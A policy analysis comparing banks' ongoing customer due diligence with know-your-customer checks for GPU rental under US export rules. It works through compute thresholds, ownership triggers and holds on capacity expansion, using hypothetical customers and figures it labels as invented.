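Britain's tax authority recovered nearly all the furlough money that Customer A took through Nationwide because it could freeze the accounts. Nobody can recover a finished computation that way. A compute provider can cut off a customer at any moment, but the customer may already have trained and downloaded a model. Banks have also been required for years to keep customer files current, while the main US rule on renting out GPUs took effect only on 19 November 2026.

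### What a 2023 proposal took from banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to run KYC checks modelled on those of banks. Providers would identify their largest customers and those customers' beneficial owners, ask what the computing power was for, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government.

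After signup, providers would watch for contracts that took a customer over a set amount of computing, orders larger than the stated project needed, and use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training a new model from a customer who said it would run a finished one. These are triggers in the banking sense. The proposal's list of possible requirements includes no periodic review of customers, though Egan and Heim wanted the government to reassess the computing threshold regularly.

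They would have set that threshold by the total number of operations a customer used, initially at about the level needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of projects. Providers would have received warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If they had not completed the checks by the time the customer reached the threshold, they would have ended access. Few risks in banking build up toward a known threshold in this way.

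Egan and Heim also drew on banking's failures. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits into smaller ones, and Egan and Heim expect AI developers to split large projects in the same way. US regulators barely enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports and to more evasion by customers. This history is useful, but it concerns whether banks filed reports. Egan and Heim borrowed the banking system's design but give no evidence of how many changes in customers its ongoing checks detect.

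### The proposal of January 2024

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require US companies selling "infrastructure as a service", such as rented servers, to verify the identity of their foreign customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). A note by the law firm Akin Gump, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, describes significant know-your-customer (KYC), monitoring and reporting duties for the providers and their foreign resellers. The proposal was mainly a response to cyberattacks, so it also covered customers without enough computing power to train a leading AI model.

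Some of the duties would have been event-driven, arising long after signup. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, another law firm's note, explains that a provider would have had to take steps to close a foreign reseller's account over malicious cyber activity, and report the activity. The provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship if it knew, or should have known, that a reseller had not fixed problems the provider had pointed out. Providers would also have had to report the training of large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

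Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. Commerce does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn it, and it is not binding unless finalized.

### The rule in force since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, concluded in 2009 that these controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, and repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that position but does not fully abandon it. BIS still controls the chips, but it now also asks who will use them remotely. A bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly had passed the House but was not yet law as of March 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

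The November rule applies if the company exporting the chips, or transferring them abroad, has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted customers. Restricted customers are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule also applies to data centres outside those countries, because the test is where the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent, although Johnson describes it as applying to data centres in those countries.

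A provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several connected buildings. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they supply to restricted customers from the rest. It also expects the threshold and the way sites are added together to be important subjects for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

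The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. Its summary of the rule gives no interval for repeating these checks. But a provider cannot safely stop at signup, because a new use of the chips can require a licence after they have arrived. BIS treats the new use as a transfer, even though the chips have not moved. The data centre's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then get the licence, even if they had no part in the original export.

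Data centres that already served restricted customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). FinCEN is also part of the Treasury, but its rule for banks requires a different kind of decision. A bank judges how risky a customer is, so a new owner may only lead to a higher risk rating and closer checks. A compute provider must determine whether it needs a licence. It does if the customer's new parent has its headquarters in China and the customer rents enough chips, however harmless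 the customer's work looks.

The two rules also treat ownership differently. A bank looks for the people who own a company, while the licence test depends on where companies are located. Suppose a Singapore holding company whose only shareholder lives in Shanghai buys Calder. A bank would record the shareholder as the beneficial owner. Under the wording of the licence test, the ultimate parent appears to be the Singapore company, which is not restricted. But the provider's due diligence must cover control by persons in China, so the provider should find the shareholder and would then have reason to ask whether the business is really run from Singapore.

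### Who needs a licence and who does not

These invented cases all involve H100s, a widely used Nvidia GPU, in a data centre in Norway with no other restricted customers.

| Customer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A German company with a Chinese parent rents 2,000 chips | Yes | The ultimate parent has its headquarters in China |
| The same company rents 500 chips | No | 500 chips are below the threshold |
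| A Chinese online shop uses 2,000 chips to recommend products | No | The rule exempts commercial recommender systems |
| An independent company from Singapore rents 2,000 chips | No | Singapore is not under a US arms embargo |
| An American company rents 2,000 chips to develop malware | No | The test is where the customer has its headquarters, not what it does |
| Calder rents 2,000 chips, and a Chinese company then buys it | Yes, after the sale | The data centre now supplies a restricted customer |

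If the answer is "yes", the customer may still be able to stay, because BIS decides licence applications case by case. Other laws may forbid the work even if the answer is "no".

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. This requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as BIS receives the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

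It is less certain whether the control covers data centres in the United States. BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary, but to data centres "wherever located" elsewhere in the rule. A provider with only American sites is probably outside this control, because a chip that never leaves the United States has not been exported. That would be a large gap, since a Chinese customer could then rent the same chips from a data centre in Texas.

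### How much computing the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them reach the threshold.

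At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, operations a second. Real jobs use only part of a chip's top speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilisation, a customer at the threshold can perform

7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

in 30 days. That is about two and a half times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, though far less than the leading models of 2026 need.

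Delays that are short by banking standards are therefore long for GPU rental. The table shows how many operations a customer could complete before a provider noticed a change of ownership.

| Time until the provider notices | With 760 H100s | With 7,600 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| One week | 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 30 days | 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
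| Six months, the average delay with yearly reviews | 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| One year, the longest delay with yearly reviews | 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

A compute provider that reviewed customers every year, as banks do with high-risk customers, could take six months on average to discover a new owner, which is enough time for six training runs of one month each. The one-month trigger delay assumed in the delay model is short compared with a three-year review cycle, but it still leaves time for one complete run.

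The threshold limits how many chips a restricted customer can use at once, whereas Egan and Heim proposed counting total operations. A customer with 700 H100s never reaches 12,000,000 TPP, but performs almost 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. Another customer who rents 7,600 chips for three days does less than a tenth as much work, but needs a licence. A limit on chips in use is easier to apply because the provider knows the number on the day it signs the contract, though a limit on total operations is closer to what the customer can achieve with the chips.

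### The main differences

| | Bank account | GPU rental |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm sees | Amounts, dates and the other party to each payment | The type and number of chips, the hours of use and how the chips are connected |
| Length of relationship | Often many years | Anything from hours to years |
| Number of customers | Sometimes millions | Few very large ones |
| Reporting channel | Suspicious activity reports | Licence applications, with no established channel for mere suspicion |
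| Sharing information with competitors | US law protects it under certain conditions | Antitrust law may restrict it |
| Supervision | Regular examinations by banking regulators | Export enforcement, with no specialised supervisor |
| Intermediaries | Other banks and payment firms | Data centre owners, resellers and subtenants |

### Use is easy to measure, but its purpose and the owner are not

Compute providers bill by the hour, so they already know how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A bank has to infer a customer's business from thousands of payments, and its software can misread them, as NatWest's did when it treated cash as cheques. A compute provider can automatically check the number of rented chips against the threshold, as often as every minute.

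GPU providers find it harder than banks to see what their customers are doing. Privacy is part of what providers sell, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest relying on outward signs, such as how the customer wants the chips connected, since training and running a model tend to need different arrangements. They concede that the two can be hard to tell apart, because both can use a lot of computing power. Even when a provider knows that a customer is training a model, the bill is only a rough guide to the model's size, because the whole project may use two to four times as much computation as the final training run.

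The exemption for recommender systems depends on knowing what the customer uses the chips for. If a Chinese online shop rents 2,000 chips to recommend products, it needs no licence, but if it trains a large language model on them, it does. The bill could be the same in both cases, so a provider that cannot see the work has to rely on the customer's word, the layout of the chips, or evidence the customer agrees to give.

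Chip-hours are probably an even poorer guide to a change of owner than payments, because a bank can at least see where the customer's money goes. If a Chinese company buys Calder, Calder's staff can run the same programs on the same chips the next morning. Egan and Heim propose looking at whether customers connect from a country of concern or send large amounts of data there. But a careful customer can disguise where it connects from, and an honest one may have staff in China. So the provider can measure very accurately how much computing a customer uses, but it is no better than a bank at telling whether the customer's owner makes it subject to the limit.

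### Fewer customers and less time

Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less than their threshold or far more, because so few companies develop leading models. These companies usually want thousands of connected chips, which they have to request in advance, and they negotiate with a sales team instead of ordering online. The provider therefore knows who its largest customers are and can question them before they start.

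The 2026 threshold is lower than the one they had in mind. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 chips cost about $1.1 million a month, compared with the $50 million estimate for GPT-4. Many more customers can afford that, and they will be less conspicuous. But a provider would still have far fewer customers to check than a bank. If a provider had 40 customers at the threshold, it would earn more than $500 million a year from them. Fully reviewing each one every month would take 480 reviews a year, which would cost $240,000 at the $500 a review that the invented bank paid. That is less than 0.05% of the revenue from those customers.

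A drawback of having few customers is that it's harder to estimate how often checks fail. The invented bank could estimate what its triggers missed by reviewing a random 3,000 customers. A provider with 40 large customers can review them all, but if it finds no undisclosed change of ownership, it learns very little about how often its checks would miss one. Each miss could also matter much more, because a single customer may use thousands of chips.

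Nobody appears to have published figures on how long large GPU rentals last. A customer with a three-year contract resembles a bank's commercial customer, and the provider will have time to review it. A customer who rents chips for 60 days may leave before any yearly review is due, so the provider would check that customer only at signup and when an event during the rental triggers a review.

### Reporting, sharing and supervision

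A bank that suspects a customer can send a suspicious activity report without proving anything. FinCEN collects these reports, and Egan and Heim note that the 2024 federal budget gave it $229 million, including money for 350 staff. They found no comparable body for identifying and policing access to computing power. The licence requirement fills only part of this gap, because a provider that applies for a licence is telling BIS about a customer it has already identified as restricted. A licence application is a poor way to report a mere suspicion, such as that a customer from Singapore is a front for a Chinese company.

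Sharing suspicions with competitors is also riskier for compute providers than for banks. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects US banks from lawsuits when they share information with each other about suspected money laundering, provided they have notified FinCEN and follow its conditions. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict similar sharing between compute providers. They see some hope in an earlier statement by US antitrust authorities that companies could properly share information about cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the other names.

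Without some exchange of this kind, a customer can split its work between providers. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated data centres has 1,500 chips, almost twice the threshold, yet each data centre supplies only 7.9 million TPP. Splitting makes large training runs less efficient, because they work best on chips with fast connections between them. If the data centres connected their sites well enough to balance the work between them, BIS might count them as linked. Splitting is therefore a more serious problem for work that divides easily, such as answering users' questions with a finished model. But legal permission to share information would not be enough by itself. Barclays did not pass the police request about Fowler Oldfield to its own investigators, although it was free to do so.

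Examiners also visit banks regularly and read customer files. Compute providers appear to have no equivalent. Egan and Heim point out that a regulator would struggle to tell whether a provider was applying the checks properly, partly because providers understand the technology better. Egan and Heim suggest rewarding whistleblowers and, because there are so few large customers, having the government spot-check the customers themselves.

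BIS can impose severe penalties on foreign companies involved in evasion. Its rule mentions temporary export prohibitions and placement on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive US technology.

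## Which banking practices would work for GPU rental?

A compute provider that wants to avoid such penalties has to keep track of who its customers are, and banks have the most experience doing this. US export rules already use banking terms. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on exporting chips to China and Macau includes the condition that the recipient use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. But banks have a mixed record with ongoing checks, and several of their practices depend on conditions that GPU rental may not meet.

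### Deciding whom to check, and when

Banks use risk tiers to decide how closely to watch each customer, but there is only weak evidence that their ratings work. Barclays kept rating Stunt & Co low-risk while the company received £46.8 million from a gold dealer that was laundering money. Tiers help only if the firm knows something at signup that separates risky customers from harmless ones. A bank has to infer a customer's risk from their trade, products and location, whereas a compute provider knows how many chips a customer has reserved, which bears directly on how much harm the customer could do. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for everyone who rents computing infrastructure and full due diligence only above a computing threshold.

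Risk tiers carry over to GPU rental, but they should be based on ownership as well as capacity. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP covers the total computing power that a data centre supplies to restricted companies. Two Chinese-owned customers with 400 H100s each could therefore put a data centre over the limit together, so a provider also needs to know who owns its medium-sized customers.

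Event triggers are plausible in principle, but nobody has published a comparison of how many changes triggers and schedules catch among similar customers. A trigger works only if a signal reaches the firm in time. GPU rental providers are better placed than banks to get signals about changes in capacity. They already collect data on chip types, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They are no better placed to get signals about changes in ownership, so banking's event triggers could be used in GPU rental but would still be weak at detecting an unannounced sale of a customer's business.

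Backstop reviews would work for GPU rental if they were more frequent than in banking. The support for them in banking comes from arithmetic, as in the delay model, and from the EU's decision to require them. No one appears to have measured how many changes they find. A review works only if the customer is still there when it falls due, so banks' intervals of one to five years are too long for GPU rental. A provider could instead check the ultimate parent of each of its largest customers every month, and of the others at each renewal.

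Random re-checks would carry over to GPU rental only for small customers, and little evidence supports them. The Dutch Banking Association's *Risk-based Industry Baseline Ongoing Due Diligence* recommends sample checks but gives no results. Random re-checks require evidence that the customer doesn't control and enough customers for a sample to be informative. A provider has so few large customers that it should check them all, but it may have thousands of small ones. If it re-checks a random 300 of 3,000 small customers and finds no undisclosed Chinese parent, probably fewer than 1 percent of its small customers have one. That could still be up to 30 customers, so the sample can rule out a widespread problem but not a rare one.

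### Deciding what to do about an alert

Banks grade their responses, from an automatic update to closing the account. The practice is widespread, but neither the consultancies nor the Dutch banks have published evidence on its outcomes. A response short of closing the account is useful only if it lowers the risk while the firm finds out more. GPU providers are well placed to do this because they can hold a customer at its current number of chips or reduce that number. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, point out that a provider can restrict or shut off access at any time, whereas nobody can control how a buyer uses an exported chip.

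Graded responses also need changes for GPU rental, because a provider still needs a licence to supply a restricted customer above the limit, however closely it monitors that customer.

The evidence is stronger for making a named person responsible for closing each alert, because NatWest, Nationwide and Barclays all failed to act on warnings they already had. These cases show what can happen when responsibility is spread across several teams, though they don't prove a named person would have acted. The Dutch Banking Association wants banks to define who does what, process alerts within a set time and record the handling of every alert in the customer's file.

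The person responsible must be able to see the whole record and stop the customer from getting more chips. A provider with a few dozen large customers can easily arrange this, so the practice would work for GPU rental. But the person should not work in sales, given how readily NatWest's investigators trusted Fowler Oldfield's relationship manager.

Reporting suspicious customers to an authority is the one banking practice that would not work for GPU rental at present. The evidence for it in banking is mixed, since reports give investigators leads but nobody knows how much crime they prevent. Reporting depends on an authority that accepts mere suspicions, has staff to read them and can protect the sender from lawsuits. Compute providers have no such authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes legally requiring them to report suspicious activity, but this is not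 law. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. A provider with a vague worry about a customer may therefore hesitate to contact it. The provider should still keep the records that a report would need, in case an investigator asks for them.

| Practice | Banking evidence | Condition | Does GPU rental meet it? | Verdict |
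|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Weak: banks gave some criminals low ratings | The firm knows facts at signup that separate risky customers from harmless ones | Yes for capacity, partly for ownership | Carries over with changes |
| Event triggers | Limited: plausible, but nobody has published a direct comparison with schedules | A signal of the change reaches the firm in time | Yes for capacity, often not for ownership | Carries over |
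| Backstop review | Limited: rests on arithmetic | The customer stays longer than the review interval | Only if the interval is short | Carries over with changes |
| Graded responses | Limited: common, but without published outcomes | Responses short of closing the account reduce the risk | Yes below the legal limit, no above it | Carries over with changes |
| Named responsibility for closing alerts | Fairly strong, but only from cases of failure | One person can see the whole record and stop the customer | Yes | Carries over |
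| Reports to an authority | Mixed: many reports, unknown effect on crime | An authority accepts, reads and protects reports | No | Does not carry over at present |
| Random re-checks | Thin: recommended, but without published results | The firm has many customers and independent evidence | Yes for small customers | Carries over with changes |

### Five triggers a provider could observe

Nobody appears to have tested a set of triggers for GPU rental. Egan and Heim's warning signs are the closest thing to a published list, and some of the triggers below are not on it.

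| Trigger | Likely innocent explanation | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A large increase in reserved capacity | A pilot project worked, and the customer is ready to train a full-size model | Egan and Heim propose it for increases beyond the stated project |
| A new payer | An investor, a grant or another company in the group now covers the bills | Inference: Egan and Heim worry about unclear funding, but no source proposes a change of payer as a trigger |
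| A new ultimate parent | A larger company bought a start-up, or a group reorganised to save tax | Inference from the licence test in the November rule |
| A change in administrators or access region | Employees left, travelled or moved to a new office | Egan and Heim propose watching for connections from a country of concern; the rest is an inference from banks' attention to new signatories |
| A new sanctions listing | The listed company merely has a similar name | Egan and Heim propose checking the lists; repeating the check every day is an inference from bank screening |

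The first trigger is the easiest to observe. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, also uses this trigger as its example of suspicious activity, describing a developer who appears to need far less computing power than it rents. To apply the trigger, a provider has to ask at signup what the project is and roughly how many chips it needs. Without that baseline, the provider can't tell whether a large order is surprising.

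A new payer or a new administrator is weak evidence by itself, and a short question to the customer usually settles it. If both change in the same month and the customer then asks for ten times as many chips, somebody may have taken over the company. A provider that handles the three events in separate queues could easily miss this.

The access-region trigger needs the most care, since honest customers will set it off and anyone trying to avoid it can do so with care. It gives a provider reason to look up the customer's owners, but little reason to refuse service. Egan and Heim wanted providers to confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI system could not acquire computing power for itself. New administrators also matter here, because a provider that verified the company at signup could later lose track of who, or what, controls the account.

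Heim and Egan write that a good indicator should detect nearly all the activity of concern and ignore nearly everything else. In 2023 they thought providers could do this easily, because the activity of concern was training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would have needed at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days. The November limit is about 760 H100s, so the customers who reach it are much less conspicuous and more of them will be harmless.

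### A customer that grows from 64 GPUs to 800

Tarn Imaging is a hypothetical Swedish company that trains models to read medical scans. On 1 February 2027 it rents 64 H100s from a data centre in Norway that supplies no other restricted customers. The provider confirms that Tarn is headquartered in Gothenburg and owned by its founders. The 64 chips amount to about 1 million TPP, or 8 percent of the limit.

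On 1 May a company headquartered in Shenzhen buys Tarn, and nobody tells the provider. Tarn still rents too few chips to put the data centre over the limit. On 1 July Tarn asks for 800 chips for a year. That is 12.6 million TPP, about 5 percent over the limit, so the provider would need a licence.

Suppose that tracing the new parent takes an analyst two weeks and that the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

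| Arrangement | When the provider finds the new parent | Operations on 800 chips by then |
|---|---|---|
| Check at signup only | Not during the one-year contract | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Yearly review | 1 February 2028 | 5.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Alert after the chips are released | 15 July 2027 | 3.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Hold until the check is complete | 15 July 2027 | None |

The signup check was accurate, but Tarn has since changed owners. The yearly review finds the new parent after seven months of unlicensed supply, though a review that happened to fall in June would have revealed the sale before the request. An alert cuts the delay to two weeks, but by then the new parent could have used more computation than OpenAI needed to train GPT-3.

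With a hold, the provider takes just as long to find the parent, but Tarn has only its original 64 chips in the meantime. Once the provider finds the parent, it can apply for a licence, refuse the request or offer fewer chips. Up to 759 H100s would stay below the limit if the data centre has no other restricted customers, although an offer that close to the limit leaves no room for a mistake.

The hold succeeds only if the analyst looks beyond Tarn's answers. If the analyst only asks Tarn to confirm its ownership, and Tarn sends the February chart, the provider will release the chips. An analyst who checks the Swedish company register and asks for the sale documents has a better chance. If the buyer has hidden the purchase behind the founders' names, all four arrangements may fail.

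An ownership trigger in May would have been better still, because the provider could have warned Tarn that a large expansion would need a licence, and Tarn could have planned for it. The hold gives a provider that missed the sale a second chance to discover it, at a time when Tarn wants something and so has a reason to answer questions.

Existing proposals come close to a hold on expansion. Egan and Heim would cut off unchecked customers at the threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have providers deny above-threshold computing to unverified users. A hold would extend this to customers the provider has already verified, because the earlier check may be out of date.

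### Why a hold is cheaper for capacity than for payments

A bank can't hold every payment until it has checked who owns the customer. Boatyards pay Calder throughout the month, and Calder has to pay wages and suppliers on time. Almost all of these payments are harmless, and delaying any of them could disrupt Calder's business. The bank therefore lets most payments through and examines the unusual ones afterwards.

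Tarn asks for a large expansion once in a year, and its existing work continues while it waits. Large requests tend to involve some waiting anyway. In 2023, when AI chips were scarce, customers who wanted more than 512 of them usually had to negotiate with the provider, according to Heim and Egan. If the provider starts the ownership check on the first day of negotiations, the check may add no delay.

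The benefit of acting in advance is also larger, because a provider that discovers Tarn's parent after two weeks can stop further use but can't undo the computation.

A hold can still be expensive if the chips are ready and the analyst is slow. At $2 per chip-hour, the additional 736 chips earn about $35,000 a day. Leaving them idle for two weeks would cost the provider almost $500,000, compared with $500 for a review. Spending more on analysts makes sense if it shortens the hold by even a day.

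Providers could avoid most holds by approving customers' expansions in advance, much as a bank sets a credit limit. If Tarn expected to need 800 chips by summer, the provider could check Tarn's owners in June and approve up to 800 chips for the next 30 days. The approval would be cancelled if Tarn's parent company changed. This is an inference from how holds work, and no source appears to propose it for GPU rental.

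### Can small providers afford it?

Customer checks have fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small firms, as they do on small banks. BlueDot lists cost among the drawbacks of customer checks in the AI industry and warns that they could create barriers for some users.

Heim and Egan argued that the costs would be manageable, because full checks would apply only to training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of that size would have cost at least $350 million on rented chips. That argument is weaker for the November limit, which a customer can reach for about $1.1 million a month.

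No one appears to have published compliance costs for small compute providers, so this example uses invented figures. A provider with 2,000 H100s earns about $35 million a year if it rents them all out around the clock at $2 an hour each. If it spent $75,000 on a half-time compliance employee, $10,000 on company data and $30,000 on 60 reviews, the total of $115,000 would be about 0.3 percent of its revenue. For a provider with 200 chips, the same programme would cost more than 3 percent of revenue. But 200 H100s can't reach the limit unless the provider's site is linked to others, so the smaller provider could reasonably do much less.

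Export compliance may still cost a small firm more than these figures suggest, because the firm will need legal advice on an unfamiliar rule. A regulator that engages less with industry adds to that cost. The firm may also have to answer questions from the provider it rents from, since Egan and Heim would have providers investigate customers who sublet their computing power.

Some providers may object that they already examine large customers thoroughly before signing a contract. Heim and Egan reply that companies sometimes do only what the law strictly requires, and that a common scheme would produce consistent reports. Commercial checks also serve a different purpose, to make sure the customer can pay. If Tarn gained a wealthy parent company in Shenzhen, the credit department would consider it a safer customer.

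### How long would honest customers wait?

Most customers who trigger a hold will have done nothing wrong. Suppose a provider receives 50 requests like Tarn's in a year, and only one comes from a company with an undisclosed Chinese parent. If every hold lasts a day and leaves the chips idle, holding the 49 honest requests costs the provider about $1.7 million in lost rent. If it has approved 44 of those customers in advance, the cost falls to about $177,000. These figures leave out the customers' losses, which could be large for a start-up racing a competitor.

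A deadline of, say, two working days would limit the harm from holding a request. If the deadline passes, the case should go to a more senior person, because automatic release would reward a customer for answering slowly. The provider should also count the holds that turned out to be unnecessary. If managers looked only at the restricted customers that analysts had missed, analysts would learn to hold too many requests, much as Dutch bank analysts learned to rate customers' risk too high.

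Honest customers may also worry about privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, that KYC for cloud providers conflicts with privacy rules. The five triggers intrude fairly little on privacy, because they rely on orders, bills, account records and public lists. Ownership checks are more intrusive, because Egan and Heim's possible requirements include owners' home addresses and identity numbers, which a provider would have to store securely.

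Inspecting what customers compute would be much harder to defend, and a hold on expansion doesn't require it. For customers who rent hardware directly, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* says that inspection might require advances in confidential computing, and that monitoring on the required scale would probably not be legally or commercially viable.

### What if customers split their use?

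If the Norwegian provider refuses Tarn's request, Tarn can ask two other providers for 400 chips each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a refused customer can spread its work over several providers or jurisdictions. Holds may encourage this, because customers can learn from them which orders attract attention.

Heim and Egan propose two ways to detect it. In the first, providers use private set intersection to compare their confidential lists of customers near the threshold. This would find Tarn if it used its own name everywhere, but it would miss three shell companies with different names unless the providers also compared who owned the companies.

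The second is for providers to tell the government every six months how much computing power they have contracted to each region. The information would go only from industry to government, which could reduce antitrust problems. The government might then notice a sudden rise in small Chinese orders that no single provider could see. But six months is long compared with a training run, and regional totals would count Tarn as Swedish unless its provider had noticed the sale.

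A single provider can do little about order splitting beyond looking for customers who divide their orders among several of its own accounts. Splitting therefore seriously limits what holds can achieve, especially for customers whose work divides easily.

### Would it become a paper exercise?

Barclays obtained a tax form that contradicted what it knew about Fowler Oldfield, and nobody followed up. A compute provider could just as easily collect a customer's ownership chart and release the chips without checking it.

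*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators inspect usage logs and system configurations as well as KYC files. Comparing the logs with the files could make it harder for a provider to claim a hold it never enforced. The logs would show when Tarn received its 800 chips, and the file would show when the analyst finished the check. If Tarn received the chips first, the provider didn't enforce the hold. Otherwise, the regulator would still have to read the check to judge whether it was any good.

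GPU providers could test their customer checks as the Dutch Banking Association recommends, using written scripts that specify what the tester does and what result to expect. A provider's auditors could create a fictitious customer renting 64 chips, then add a Chinese parent company to the company data and request 800 chips, without warning the analysts. They would learn whether the system held the request, and whether the analyst found the parent company or just accepted the customer's answer. The provider could repeat the test with a new payer or a holding company in Singapore.

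The association also tells banks to consider dropping a control that takes a lot of time but reduces little risk, and to count the cost of keeping it. If a GPU provider asked customers 500 questions in a year because of access-region alerts and got no useful answers, it could test whether the alerts detect planted cases. If they don't, its analysts' time would be better spent tracing the owners of customers who want more chips.
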